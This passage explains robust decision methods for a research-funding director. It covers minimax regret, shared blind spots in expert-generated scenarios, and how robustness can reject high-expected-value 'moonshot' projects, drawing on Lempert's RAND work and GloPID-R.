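She can avoid some of the blandness by making the whole portfolio robust instead of each project. If she spends a third of the budget on the rules and two thirds on recovery, her largest regret falls to about 67, the lowest possible for any division of the money among the three original projects. The two funded projects are each worthless in one scenario, but not in the same one. This division leaves nothing for the decision tools, which are useful in every scenario. But the portfolio's expected value is only about 27, so she would give up more than a quarter of the expected value of the decision tools.

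A second danger is that all the scenarios share a blind spot. A computer can generate thousands of futures by varying the numbers in a model, but it won't vary anything the model leaves out. Lempert and colleagues therefore asked a group of RAND experts to imagine surprises that broke with current trends, and tested policies against those too. This helps, but experts from one institution may overlook the same things. GloPID-R's eight advisers all worked in or around global health, so they might have missed a political change that would have been obvious to a diplomat. The director could ask critics of her foundation to write some of the scenarios.

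Robust methods can also reject the project with the highest expected value. Suppose a fourth scenario has a 5% chance, and one project would be worth 1,000 in it and nothing in the others. Its expected value is 50, higher than that of any other project in the example. But a director who ranks projects by the number of scenarios in which they help would put it last. If she minimised her largest regret instead, she would put it first, even if the scenario had only a one-in-a-million chance. She needs at least a rough probability to judge whether the scenario is likely enough to justify the project.

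Lempert and colleagues accept that robustness is the wrong aim for some people, such as an entrepreneur who will risk a lot for a chance of great wealth. A foundation is in some ways more like that entrepreneur than like a government. If a grant fails, the foundation usually loses only money and time, whereas a successful grant might prevent a catastrophe. A government that chooses the wrong emergency plan can lose many lives, as Britain's influenza plan showed.

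The director could therefore reserve part of her budget for projects that would be decisive in one scenario, and judge each by how much it would achieve in that scenario and whether the scenario is at least believable. GloPID-R's advisers allowed for such projects with their "moonshots". But when the organisers asked them to vote on which moonshots to recommend, too few replied to make a quorum.
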